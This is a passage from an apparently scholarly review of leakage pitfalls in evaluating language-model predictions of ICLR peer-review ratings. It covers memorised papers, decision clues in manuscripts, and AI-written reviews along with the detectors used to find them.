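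| Type of leakage | How it could happen when predicting review ratings |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers measure accuracy on the papers they used to train the predictor |
| Joint processing | They fill in missing aspect scores using all the papers, including the test papers |
| Feature selection on test data | They keep the aspects that best predict the test papers' ratings |
| Duplicates | A rejected paper that its authors resubmitted later is in both the training and the test data |
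| Illegitimate features | The predictor sees text that reveals the rating |
| Temporal leakage | The predictor trains on papers from 2021 and "forecasts" ratings from 2019 |
| Dependent samples | Different reviews of one paper are in both the training and the test data |
| Sampling bias | Researchers leave out borderline papers, which are the hardest to predict |

The DeepSeek-R1 simulation discussed earlier had sampling bias because it left out ICLR papers with middling scores. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar case, a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline patients.

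Illegitimate features are harder to identify, because a feature can be legitimate for one purpose and not for another. One study used patients' blood pressure medication to predict whether they had high blood pressure. That makes the task trivial, and a doctor seeing a new patient would not have the information. Kapoor and Narayanan don't divide this type of leakage further, since judging a feature takes knowledge of the field. They ask researchers to justify each feature.

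### Reviews that supply both the features and the rating

One of the two ways H can reveal Y is through the text of the review. A reviewer who has decided on a 3 writes a review that justifies a 3, and may state the verdict outright. The extraction model isn't instructed to ignore that verdict when it fills in the ten aspects.

The other form of leakage would remain even if the extraction were perfect. A reviewer who dislikes a paper for a reason their colleagues don't share lowers both H and Y, so H predicts Y partly because both reflect the same personal opinion.

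Whether this second overlap is leakage depends on what the predictor is for. Tan and colleagues imagine a conference that asks its reviewers about only two or three aspects and then predicts the average rating they would have given. Those reviewers' personal opinions would be available, so they are a legitimate part of H. The verdict in the text would not be available, because a reviewer who answers a question about novelty hasn't written a full review. If the predictor is meant to show how good the paper is, or what a different panel would think of it, both kinds of overlap are leakage.

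A related problem arises when researchers give a model part of a human review and then compare its output with that review. Lu, Qu and Gurevych (2026), in *Judgment-Grounded Expansion for Peer Review Generation*, study a tool that uses a language model to expand a reviewer's short judgement, for example that the paper's novelty is a strength, with evidence from the paper. To test the tool at scale, they replaced the reviewer's input with aspects and strength or weakness labels taken from human reviews. With this information, ten of twelve models gave a larger share of overall scores within half a point of the reviewer's. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the share rose from 67% to 77%.

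The labels are legitimate for that tool because a real user would supply the judgement. Lu and colleagues used bare labels partly to keep the reviewer's wording out of the input. But the gain is not evidence that the models became better at judging papers, since a list of mostly weaknesses already suggests a low score.

### How much overlap can inflate a correlation

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that each paper has a quality q, which varies between papers with a variance of 1. Three reviewers rate it, and each adds an independent error e with a variance of 2, which covers personal opinion as well as mistakes:

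sᵣ = q + eᵣ

Any two reviewers' ratings then have a correlation of 1/3, which is realistic for a machine learning conference. Let the feature be the first reviewer's rating, s₁, and the target be the mean of all three, Y. Averaging three ratings divides the error variance by three:

Var(s₁) = 1 + 2 = 3

Var(Y) = 1 + 2/3 = 5/3

The feature and the target share the paper's quality, but they also share e₁, which makes up a third of the total error in Y:

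Cov(s₁, Y) = 1 + 2/3 = 5/3

corr(s₁, Y) = (5/3) / √(3 × 5/3) = 0.745

Now let the target be the mean of the other two reviewers, M. Its variance is 1 + 2/2 = 2, and quality is all that it shares with s₁:

corr(s₁, M) = 1 / √(3 × 2) = 0.408

The same reviewer's rating now explains 17% of the target's variance, down from 56%. If the feature is instead the average of all three ratings, its correlation with Y is 1.0 because the feature is the target.

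For comparison, a judge who knew every paper's quality exactly would correlate with Y at only 1 / √(5/3) = 0.775. By this measure, a single reviewer looks almost as good as that judge, and the average of three reviewers looks better.

H is less direct than a rating because a model infers it from text, but this provides less protection against leakage than it might seem. Suppose extraction is poor and adds a further independent error with a variance of 3, so that an extracted score correlates at only 0.71 with the reviewer's real one. The average of three extracted scores would still correlate at 0.79 with Y, slightly higher than the perfect judge's correlation. Averaging reduces the extraction errors but keeps the personal opinions that are also in Y.

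### Agreement scores that contain the human answer

A conference might want people to check the aspects where the AI is least reliable, meaning those where reviewers tend to disagree with it. Tan and colleagues test this as a baseline and describe two ways to measure disagreement. The first uses a model to compare the AI assessment with the human review and score how much the reviewer agrees, from 0 to 1. The second is the distance between the AI's score and the reviewer's, |A − H|.

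Both measures contain the human score. If the AI score for novelty is 0.75 and its distance from the human score is 0.50, the human score must be 0.25, because the only other possibility, 1.25, is above the scale's maximum of 1. A predictor given the AI score and the distance would in effect have been given the human score.

Using the measure only to choose which aspects a person should check would still leak information, because choosing novelty would indicate that the reviewer disagreed about novelty. A real conference also could not use the measure this way, because it would need the human review before it could decide whether to ask for one.

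Tan and colleagues avoid this leakage by predicting disagreement from the AI's scores alone. They fit a regression on training papers that have both human and AI assessments, and apply it to new papers using only the AI's scores. The regression can learn that a model's high scores for novelty tend to be too high, but not that a particular reviewer disagreed with a particular score.

With the human answer removed, the method was weak. When it chose two aspects per paper, the MAE was 0.564 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.580 when the aspects were chosen at random. For GPT-4.1 it was slightly worse than random, at 0.607 compared with 0.591. (These figures are for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights on its inputs small.)

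### Choosing aspects without learning from the test papers

A rule for deciding which aspects need a human judgement also has to learn from ratings, because it looks for the aspects that most improve the prediction of Y. If it learns from the test papers' ratings, it will favour aspects that happened to work on those papers. Tan and colleagues prevent this with *cross-fitting*:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the papers for testing.
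2. Divide the other 80% into five groups.
3. For each group, fit the selection rule on the other four groups, and use it to choose aspects for the papers in this one.
4. Train the predictor on all five groups, using the aspects chosen in step 3.
5. Choose aspects for the test papers with a rule fitted only on training papers, then measure the error.

They repeat the whole procedure with 20 random splits. Step 1 keeps the test ratings out of the rule. Step 3 makes the training papers resemble the test papers, because no paper's own rating affects which of its aspects the rule selects. Without step 3, the predictor would learn from selected aspects that fitted the ratings unusually well, and would rely on them too much for new papers.

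One of their rules can choose different aspects for different papers, and it needs a second layer of cross-fitting. It starts with a model that predicts a paper's rating from A and one human aspect. If that prediction is m, the rule gives the aspect a value of

2Ym − m² = Y² − (Y − m)²

The smaller the error Y − m, the more valuable the aspect appears. But if the model had been trained on this paper, it could reproduce Y almost exactly, making even a useless aspect appear valuable. Tan and colleagues therefore divide each training set into five groups again, so that m always comes from a model that was not trained on the paper.

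This kind of leakage would probably have been small here even without cross-fitting. Ten aspects allow only 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and each training set has about 2,700 papers. When the main linear rule could use three aspects, it selected the same three for every paper in every split, so including the test ratings in the selection could hardly have changed the result.

Researchers can also leak information from the test papers through their own choices. Tan and colleagues compare their learned rule with a fixed list (claims and evidence first, then originality, then significance), and the learned rule is never significantly better. The list has the same order as a ranking of the aspects by how much they helped prediction in the same data. If the researchers chose that order after seeing those results, they used information from the test papers to make the list. Kapoor and Narayanan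 point out that leakage often arises because researchers can see the whole dataset while they build their models. Choosing the list from 2019 papers and testing it only on 2021 papers would rule out this leak.

### Predicting the reviewers whose text was left out

To remove the overlap between H and Y, Tan and colleagues change the target. They take H from one review and predict the average rating of the paper's other reviewers. If a paper has n reviewers with an average rating of Y, and the omitted reviewer gave it s, this held-out-reviewer target is

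(nY − s) / (n − 1)

If three reviewers rate a paper 4, 5 and 6, the mean rating Y is 5. If H comes from the reviewer who gave the 4, the target is the mean of the other two ratings, (3 × 5 − 4) / 2 = 5.5. If H comes from the reviewer who gave the 6, the target is 4.5.

Each paper now appears in the data once per review, which creates a new risk of leakage. A describes the paper, so it is identical every time the paper appears and can be used to identify it. Suppose that two of the three appearances were in the training data, with targets of 5.5 and 5. A flexible predictor could use A to match the third appearance to those two and predict something close to 5, without having learned anything about what makes a good paper. Tan and colleagues therefore split the data by paper, so that all reviews of a paper are on the same side of the split. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a medical study without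 this safeguard, in which tissue samples from the same patients were in both the training and test data.

The test has six configurations, which pair each of three language models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) with ridge regression or gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees. With the ordinary target and H averaged over all the reviews, H alone had an MAE of 0.47 to 0.50 and A alone had 0.70 to 0.82. With one review and the held-out target, H alone had a higher MAE than A alone in five of the six configurations. For GPT-5-mini with ridge regression, the MAE was 0.854 for H and 0.771 for A.

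### Separating leakage from the noise of one reviewer

That reversal can't be attributed entirely to leakage, because two things changed at once. The target no longer included the reviewer's own rating, and H came from one person instead of several, so that person's quirks no longer averaged out. An intermediate test by Tan and colleagues helps separate the two changes. It took H from a single randomly chosen review but kept the ordinary target, and H alone was less accurate than the average over all reviews.

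The table below adds a rough estimate of how well the reviewers' actual ratings would have done in each test. The estimate assumes that two reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 1/3, as in the example, that papers have three or four reviews, and that errors follow a bell curve. The published errors imply that Y has a standard deviation of about 1.07, so a predictor that gave every paper the average rating would have an MAE of about 0.86.

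| Human information | Rating to predict | Estimated MAE using actual ratings | MAE using H | MAE using A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | Average of all reviewers | 0 | 0.481 | 0.711 |
| One review | Average of all reviewers | 0.57–0.61 | Higher than 0.481 | 0.704 |
| One review | Average of the other reviewers | 0.81–0.86 | 0.854 | 0.771 |

(The figures for H and A are for GPT-5-mini with ridge regression. A's error differs slightly between the first two rows because the 0.704 counts each paper once per review.)

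The last two rows use the same human information, so noise in the review can't explain the change between them. The target does become harder to predict because it averages one fewer rating. The size of this effect can be seen in A, which uses no human review and whose error rose by only 0.06 to 0.07 points across the six configurations. The error when predicting from a reviewer's actual rating would rise by an estimated 0.20 to 0.29 points, so at least about two-thirds of that rise would be leakage.

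Even without leakage, one reviewer's rating is a poor guide to what other reviewers think, with an estimated error only about a tenth below that of a constant guess. The 0.854 for H is close to what the reviewer's own rating would probably achieve, so the extraction seems to have kept much of the useful information. The weak result mostly reflects how little reviewers agree.

The result for the average of all reviews looks suspicious by the same method. A perfect judge of quality would have an estimated MAE of 0.50 to 0.54 on the ordinary target, or 0.45 to 0.50 if two reviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.4. H did about as well, although it is only a language model's reading of some reviews.

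A fairer test would keep the averaging and remove the overlap. With four reviews per paper, researchers could extract H from two of them and predict the average rating of the other two. In the example above, the average ratings of the two pairs have a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.41 between one reviewer's rating and the average of a pair.

The held-out target probably still gives H a slight advantage, because the public reviews are usually the post-discussion versions. A review can therefore reflect what the other reviewers thought, even though the target leaves out the rating given by the review's own author.

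### Which conclusions survive

Tan and colleagues conclude that AI assessments plus 20–30% of the human information perform about as well as full human review. The figures support this on the ordinary target, where A plus three human aspects had an MAE of 0.475, compared with 0.481 for all ten human aspects without A. But "full human review" here means features taken from the reviews behind Y. The result shows that a few aspects are enough to reconstruct a rating the reviewers had already given, but not that the combination would assess a new paper as well as a panel would.

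Human input also helps much less when the target is held out and only one review is used. On the ordinary target, adding three human aspects to A cut the error by a third, from 0.711 to 0.475. With one review and the held-out target, adding all ten aspects cut it by only 0.016 to 0.043 points, or 2–6%. Part of this difference comes from using one review instead of several, so the true benefit of a whole panel's answers is probably somewhere in between.

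The finding that a few aspects provide most of the information holds up better. On the held-out target, two aspects gave 86–94% of the improvement from all ten, compared with 92–96% on the ordinary target with the same reviews. But the total improvement was very small, so 90% of it is only a few hundredths of a rating point.

This kind of leakage does not affect A's own results, but they are modest. A constant guess had an error of about 0.86, which GPT-5-mini's signal reduced to about 0.70 and Gemini's to only 0.80 to 0.82. This accuracy depends on human ratings to train the predictor. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly for an overall score, it was off by an average of 1.91 points.

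It would be a mistake to reverse the original conclusion and say that the model judges papers better than a reviewer does, because the comparison is with features extracted from one person's text. The models may also have an unfair advantage of their own, since the papers date from 2019 and 2021 and the models may have learned how they were received.

Predictions of acceptance have the same leakage problem as predictions of ratings, and it is harder to fix. Tan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for H alone and 0.67 to 0.81 for A alone, but area chairs made those decisions after reading the reviews that H came from. Researchers can leave one reviewer out of an average rating, but they can't remove one reviewer's influence from a paper's single decision.

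### When one model produces both A and H

Changing the target doesn't remove errors that A and H share. Each of the three language models both scored the papers and interpreted the human reviews. The extraction prompt leaves out the paper's text but includes its title and year. A model that favours a fashionable topic or recognises a famous title could therefore raise both the AI score and the score it extracts from the human reviews.

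A constant bias wouldn't matter much, because correlations ignore it and the predictor corrects for it. Errors that vary from paper to paper are the problem. Suppose that a model's real assessment and a reviewer's real opinion each have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.30 between them. The model then adds an error with a variance of 0.5 to each score. If it adds the same error to both, the measured correlation is

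(0.30 + 0.50) / 1.50 = 0.53

With two unrelated errors of the same size, it would be 0.30 / 1.50 = 0.20.

Shared errors can also make A look useful when it isn't. Suppose now that the model's assessment has nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion, which is what the predictor has to estimate. H alone explains 67% of the variation in that opinion (1 / 1.5). Adding A raises this to 75%, even though A contains no information about the opinion. A high A is a sign that the shared error is positive, so the predictor learns to adjust H downwards:

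estimate = 0.75H − 0.25A

For GPT-5-mini, adding A to all ten human aspects raised the AUC for acceptance from about 0.87 to 0.91. A may capture qualities of the papers that reviewers missed, or it may help correct GPT-5-mini's misreadings of the reviews. At a conference where reviewers entered their own aspect scores, there would be no such misreadings, so any benefit from correcting them would disappear.

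One check is to take A from one language model and H from another. This would need no new reviews, because Tan and colleagues already have both signals from three language models. If A then added less to H, shared errors would be a likely cause. The check could still miss errors that both models make.

### A test with independent human scores

A stronger test would collect the human aspect scores directly. One group of qualified reviewers would read each paper and score its aspects, without writing a full review or seeing anyone else's. A second group would give overall ratings, and the average of those ratings would be the target. No model would then interpret the human answers, and no reviewer's opinion would contribute to both the aspect scores and the target.

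Some reviewers in the first group should answer questions about only two or three aspects, as the proposed system would require. Their answers might differ from what a model finds in a complete review. A reviewer asked only about originality may read the experiments less carefully, or may need almost as long as for a full review, which would remove most of the time saving.

The effect is probably small, so a test would need many papers to detect it. Suppose that adding human scores reduces the average error by 0.03 points, and that the reduction varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.3. The test would then need about 780 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. If one person scores the aspects of each paper and two give overall ratings, this requires more than 2,300 assessments.

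Existing ICLR data allow a less demanding version. Researchers could use one reviewer's scores for soundness, presentation and contribution as H, take A from a language model, and predict the other reviewers' average overall rating. This would remove the extraction errors and the overlap without extra reviewing, but it would cover only three aspects, all scored by people who were also writing a full review. Using copies of the reviews from before the discussion, like those Kargaran and colleagues saved, would also keep reviewers' influence on one another out of the scores.

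## Leakage through the model's memory, the paper's text and AI-written human reviews

Holding out a reviewer's rating stops leakage from the human reviews that supply a predictor's features. The AI signal comes from the paper alone, but it can still leak, because the model may have memorized the paper's outcome or the PDF may contain signs of the decision. Some reviewers also have a language model write their reviews, which is a problem for the human side of the comparison.

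### What a model may remember about a decided paper

Language models learn from web text. ICLR's reviews and decisions are on public pages, and accepted papers also appear in conference programmes, on authors' websites and in later papers that cite them. A model trained after a decision may therefore have learned from the paper, its reviews and the decision itself. The training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, shows only whether this was possible.

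Guo tested for this in November 2026 by giving models only a paper's title, with web search off. Guo asked each model whether it had seen the paper and had it guess the first author, the venue and whether the paper was accepted. The titles came from 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers and 30 ICLR 2027 submissions still under review. Guo also made up 20 titles as a control.

Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of the 60 decided papers and named a first author for 27 papers, all correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised 24 and named all 24 first authors correctly. Neither model recognised any of the invented titles. A title alone rarely reveals who wrote a paper, so the models almost certainly remember these papers. Opus 5.5 recognised 10 of the 15 orals, but also 6 of the 15 rejected papers and 4 of the 15 withdrawn ones, so its memory isn't limited to famous papers.

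Other models recognised far fewer. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon recognised one each, and Gemini 4 Carbon recognised three. Of the 30 papers still under review, Opus 5.5 recognised two and Fable 5.2 recognised one, probably because authors often post a public preprint before a conference decides.

### Whether memory changes the verdict

A model can know a paper without using that knowledge in its review. Guo's review form also asked whether the model recognised the paper. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 11 of 39 decided ICLR 2026 papers, and it recommended accepting all 11. To estimate how many it would have accepted anyway, Guo used its acceptance rate on unrecognised papers with the same outcome:

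| Outcome at ICLR | Accepted when Opus 4.6 claimed recognition | Accepted otherwise | Expected acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3.0 |
| Poster | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 1.2 |
| Rejected, average rating of 5 or more | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 | 0.6 |
| Withdrawn | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 11 of 11 | | 5.1 |

Even allowing for how few papers these rates are based on, Guo puts the probability of 11 acceptances by chance at 0.0006.

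Opus 4.6 probably wasn't remembering the decisions on these papers. ICLR had rejected three of the 11 and the authors had withdrawn another, so a model that remembered the outcomes would have rejected those four. Opus 4.6 also recognised none of the 11 from their titles. It claimed to recognise 19 ICLR 2027 submissions that first appeared online three to nine months after its release, and recommended accepting 15 of them, so it may simply claim to recognise papers it rates highly.

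Opus 5.5, which does remember many papers, shows no such pattern. It reported recognising the paper in 14 reviews and recommended acceptance in five of them, the number expected. It also recognised another 18 papers from their titles, none of which Opus 4.6 recognised. ICLR had accepted eight of these. If Opus 5.5 had been repeating decisions from memory, it would have recommended accepting all eight, but it recommended accepting only three.

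Konan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.5, whose training text ends in December 2025, after the ICLR 2025 decisions but before those for 2026. They asked it in five ways whether it remembered the decisions on 200 ICLR papers. Given only the title, it said it remembered 30% of the 2025 decisions and 7% of the 2026 ones, which could not have been in its training text. It answered "accept" for 65% of the papers it said it remembered, and its balanced accuracy on them was 44%, no better than guessing.

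Recognising a paper didn't help GPT-5.5 predict the decision on it either. It was right about 58% of the papers it recognised in at least one of the five tests and 65% of those it never recognised. With 121 and 78 papers in the two groups, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −21 to +7 points, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. On the full test set, GPT-5.5 was right about 61% of the 2025 papers and 65% of the 2026 papers. If it had relied on remembered decisions, it should have done better on the 2025 papers.

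The papers used by Tan and colleagues seem more exposed to this problem, because the decisions on them had been public for years before the models came out. But when they asked GPT-5-mini directly for a decision, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that ICLR had rejected, so it clearly wasn't reproducing memorized decisions. Its aspect scores could still reflect training data about a paper's later reputation.

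### What recognition probes miss

A title probe and a question in the review form may each miss a paper that the other would catch, because the model may recall a paper from its full text but not from its title, or the reverse. For Opus 5.5, title probes flagged 24 of the 40 decided papers in Guo's review sample, but the model's answers on the review form indicated recognition in only 14 reviews. Guo therefore used both checks and excluded a paper if either flagged it.

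Konan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 to continue each paper's abstract from its title. They compared the results with the real abstracts using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The average score on ICLR papers was 0.003 out of 1. Two abstracts on unrelated subjects would normally score much higher, because they share words such as "the", "of" and "we", so the model probably declined to answer in most cases. Konan and colleagues take the low score as a sign that the model could not recall the content, but refusals are little evidence of what it remembers.

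A model can also have *hindsight* without having memorized the paper. Suppose a 2019 paper proposed an unusual training method that later became standard. A model trained in 2025 on hundreds of papers that use the method may rate the original highly for significance, even if the original wasn't in its training data. The reviewers in 2019 had no such information. Asking the model about the paper's title wouldn't reveal this advantage. Hindsight can also reduce agreement with the reviewers if they rejected an idea that later succeeded.

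One safeguard is to use a model trained before the decisions were made. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* used GPT-4o to generate reviews of 2025 papers because GPT-5 had probably trained on the real reviews. Konan and colleagues built PaperScorer on Qwen2.5 for the same reason. They then retrained the text version on Qwen3, whose training text includes the ICLR 2025 decisions, and its accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% on Qwen2.5. However, results from an older model may not apply to current ones.

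### Signs of the decision in the manuscript

After a conference accepts a paper, the authors upload a final version with their names, affiliations and acknowledgements, and often a link to their code. A rejected paper usually stays online in its anonymous form, so files downloaded later reveal the decision.

Konan and colleagues found that in the public ICLR 2024 files, author names were visible in 99.7% of accepted papers and 0.4% of rejected ones. Acknowledgements appeared in 73.9% and 1.7%, respectively. On a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, a program that only checked for author names would be right more than 99% of the time.

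Less obvious clues can come from the way researchers collect the papers. In the 2024 part of the dataset behind DeepReview, the multi-stage reviewing system, 78.7% of accepted papers still contained typesetting code, compared with 41.2% of rejected ones. A program that accepted every paper with such code and rejected the rest would be right 69% of the time on a balanced sample, slightly better than PaperScorer, which takes the whole paper as input.

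The usual remedy is to delete the clues. Guo removed author names and acknowledgements and cut each paper off at the references. Konan and colleagues deleted identifying text and blanked out the same areas in the page images. This wasn't enough for ICLR 2024 papers. The author names had pushed the rest of the first page down, so the introduction started at a different height in accepted papers even after the names were removed. Models that read page images remained unusually accurate on that year's papers, and Konan and colleagues left the year out.

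Deleting names also doesn't make a paper anonymous to a model that remembers who wrote it. Opus 5.5 could name the first author of 27 papers from the title alone, so reputation could still affect its reviews after the names are deleted. Guo cites two other 2026 studies in which models identified who wrote anonymised papers.

Cleaning also cannot undo the revisions that authors make in response to reviews, sometimes in coloured text so that reviewers can find them. Researchers can avoid these revisions by using the original submissions, but Konan and colleagues report that these are no longer public for ICLR 2024, 2025 or 2026. For future studies, researchers will need to save the files when the conference first releases them.

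It is hard to tell how much these revisions help a predictor. PaperScorer was right for 70.9% of papers from 2025 and 66.5% from 2026, when ICLR froze the discussion early. We would expect a drop if revisions contain clues, but the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were also closer together in 2026 (1.44 points apart, down from 1.67), which makes decisions harder to predict from any version.

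The problem may be worse in PaperScorer's second dataset, drawn from the preprint server arXiv. Accuracy there was 77%, compared with 68% on ICLR papers, even though the labels are less reliable. Konan and colleagues counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. They rebuilt every PDF in anonymous form, which removed the visible clues, but the accepted papers were often versions uploaded after review. Some of the "rejected" papers may also be drafts that nobody submitted, which would be easy to recognise. Either explanation would make accuracy on this dataset a poor guide to how well a model predicts real decisions.

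### Human reviews that a language model wrote

All the measures of agreement so far assume that humans wrote the human reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, tested this assumption on the roughly 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. Pangram sells software that detects AI-written text. The version Emi used sorts a text into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half of them all.

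ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, but Emi says that having a model write the whole review may have broken the conference's code of ethics. ICLR first responded to complaints by saying it would use detectors only to decide which reviews area chairs should look at. In its retrospective, ICLR reports that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs could take this into account when flagging low-quality reviews. The organisers call the accuracy of detectors "far from perfect" and did not want to penalise people who had only used a model to help with the writing.

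*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* looked at how such reviews differ from others, using more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). It detects AI text by word frequency. The method treats the words of a review as a mixture of two vocabularies:

P(word) = α · P(word in AI text) + (1 − α) · P(word in human text)

It then finds the α that best fits the review. The study counted a review as AI-aided if α was above 0.15, as it was for 26.65% of reviews at ICLR 2025. This category is broader than Pangram's "fully AI-generated" because it includes reviews that people wrote with some AI help.

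Ratings in AI-aided reviews were 0.24 points higher on average than in other reviews, among papers that had both kinds of review and did not themselves seem AI-aided. The gap was about 0.4 to 0.5 points for papers that a separate human reviewer had rated 3 or lower, and it disappeared for strong papers. AI-aided reviews seemed to favour AI-aided papers in particular, mostly because such papers were more common among the weak submissions.

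For comparison, the study also had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers on its own. Its ratings of papers that did not seem AI-aided were 1.62 points above those of the human reviewers. Most people who use a model therefore don't seem to just copy its rating. Emi, however, concludes that reviewers at ICLR 2026 were letting the model judge the paper, because the more AI text a review contained, the higher its score. That may be true of many fully generated reviews, but reviewers who use AI could also be more lenient to begin with.

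### How AI-written reviews affect measured agreement

If some of the "human" reviews came from a model, a simulated review will partly be compared with other AI reviews. Suppose that a share w of the reviews are AI-written, and that both kinds have the same average rating and spread. The measured correlation between a model and a single reviewer is then

r(measured) = (1 − w) · r(model–human) + w · r(model–AI)

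*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* provides rough values for these correlations. Its two models' ratings correlated at 0.15 with a reviewer's ratings and at 0.49 with each other. If w is 0.21, the measured correlation would be 0.79 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.49 = 0.22.

The human-human baseline would hardly change. If two real people have a correlation of 0.18, then mixing in the same share of AI-written reviews gives

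0.79² × 0.18 + 2 × 0.79 × 0.21 × 0.15 + 0.21² × 0.49 = 0.18

In this example, the model's agreement with people would appear to be 0.22 instead of 0.15, putting it above the agreement between people (0.18) rather than slightly below it.

The real effect is probably smaller, because reviews by two models with the same instructions are likely to agree more with each other than a simulated review would with one that a human reviewer generated using an unknown model and prompt. The effect on average ratings should also be modest. If a quarter of the reviews of weak papers are half a point too generous, the human average rises by about 0.1 points.

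But even a small bias matters when the differences are small. In Guo's matched test, three models beat a single human reviewer by only 0.17 to 0.21, and Guo acknowledges that some of the human reviews may be AI-assisted. Repeating the test without the reviews that a detector flags would show how much of the advantage remains.

AI-written human reviews may affect comparisons of reasons and aspect scores more than comparisons of ratings. A reviewer may decide on a 4 and then ask a model to write the justification, so many of the criticisms may come from the model.

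Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are almost certainly human-written, but any current model may have trained on them. Recent reviews are less likely to be in the training data but more likely to be AI-written.

### How far to trust the detectors

Pangram's detector seems to produce very few false positives on human-written reviews. As a control, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. It classified none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. Even if it wrongly classified 1 in 10,000 as fully generated, such errors would account for only about eight of the 15,899 reviews.

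But the distinction that matters most here is between fully generated reviews and those that a model wrote up from a reviewer's detailed notes, where the judgement is still human. Testing the detector on old human-written reviews doesn't measure how often it mistakes the second kind for the first. The same uncertainty affects papers. NeurIPS explains that a Pangram score of 100% means that every stretch of a paper contains some AI text, not that AI wrote all of it.

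Other detectors may be much less reliable. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 of them on a dataset with 788,984 AI-written reviews and matching human ones. They conclude that AI text is difficult to identify in an individual review. The word-frequency method in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* may also miss text from models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because its AI vocabulary comes from those two.

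*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* checked Pangram's results differently, by searching 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 submissions for accusations that a reviewer had used AI. The search found 58 cases. Pangram had classified 50 of these reviews as fully AI-generated and only two as fully human. This supports the detector, but perhaps less strongly than the numbers suggest, because Pangram had put its results online and some authors may have looked up their reviews before complaining. The check also covers only reviews that authors found suspicious.

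Catching reviewers while they use a language model seems to work even less well. ICML 2026 put hidden watermarks in its PDFs to identify reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model but did so anyway. It flagged about 1% of all reviews. In a survey that Guo cites, 22.5% of reviewers under that rule admitted to using one. The two percentages have different bases, but the watermarks probably missed most of the violations. Removing flagged reviews therefore makes a dataset cleaner, but researchers should still expect some of the remaining reviews to have been written with a language model.

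### How similar AI reviews are to one another

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* used Pangram's labels to compare the wording and content of fully AI-generated ICLR 2026 reviews with those of all other reviews. It converted each review into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. For reviews of different papers, the average similarity was 0.486 among fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 among the others. The gap is small, and about half of it disappears when the reviews are of similar length (0.480 and 0.471).

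The researchers found much larger gaps when they generated reviews of 60 papers themselves. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when models wrote them and 0.811 when ICLR's reviewers did. Reviews of different papers scored 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.470 for ICLR's reviewers. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the reviews submitted to ICLR appeared in fewer than 1%.

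Part of this larger gap comes from the experiment's design. Every generated review followed the same detailed format and was about 1,340 words long, around three times the length of a typical ICLR review. Reviews were much less uniform when reviewers used AI on their own, with different models and prompts. Still, the gap grew when the researchers compared only weaknesses and questions, where reviews of the same paper scored 0.835 for models and 0.658 for ICLR's reviewers. A conference that used one model with one prompt for all its reviews would probably get less variety than ICLR's reviewers provided.

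### Do human scores predict decisions better?

The same researchers tested how well human and AI scores predict ICLR 2026 decisions. Here the AI reviews are ones that reviewers submitted and Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. For each paper, the researchers averaged the two kinds of score separately and calculated the AUC against the final decision:

| Papers included | Number | AUC, human reviews | AUC, AI reviews | AUC, all reviews |
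|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

Human scores predict the decisions better in both rows, but the comparison favours them in at least two ways. The first is the number of reviews. Only about a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so in the top row a single AI score typically competes with a less noisy average of two or three human ones. The gap falls from 0.112 to 0.047 among papers with at least two of each, so more than half of it may come from averaging. (These are also different papers, so the two rows aren't perfectly comparable.)

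The human scores' other advantage is that area chairs saw all the scores before deciding and probably trusted the human ones more. ICLR had told them which reviews both detectors flagged. If they gave those reviews less weight, the AUC of the AI scores would fall even if the scores were sound.

The last column has the same problem. Adding the AI scores to the human ones raises the AUC from 0.822 to 0.884. This may be because the AI reviews contain useful information, or because the area chairs took them into account.

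The researchers could make the comparison fairer by testing how well one human review and one AI review of each paper predict another human reviewer's rating. Each score would then come from a single review, and neither would have affected the target rating, because ICLR reset its 2026 scores to their pre-discussion values. In a related comparison, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of AI-aided reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 agreed with the final decision. The gap is small, but this comparison also uses decisions that the reviews influenced.

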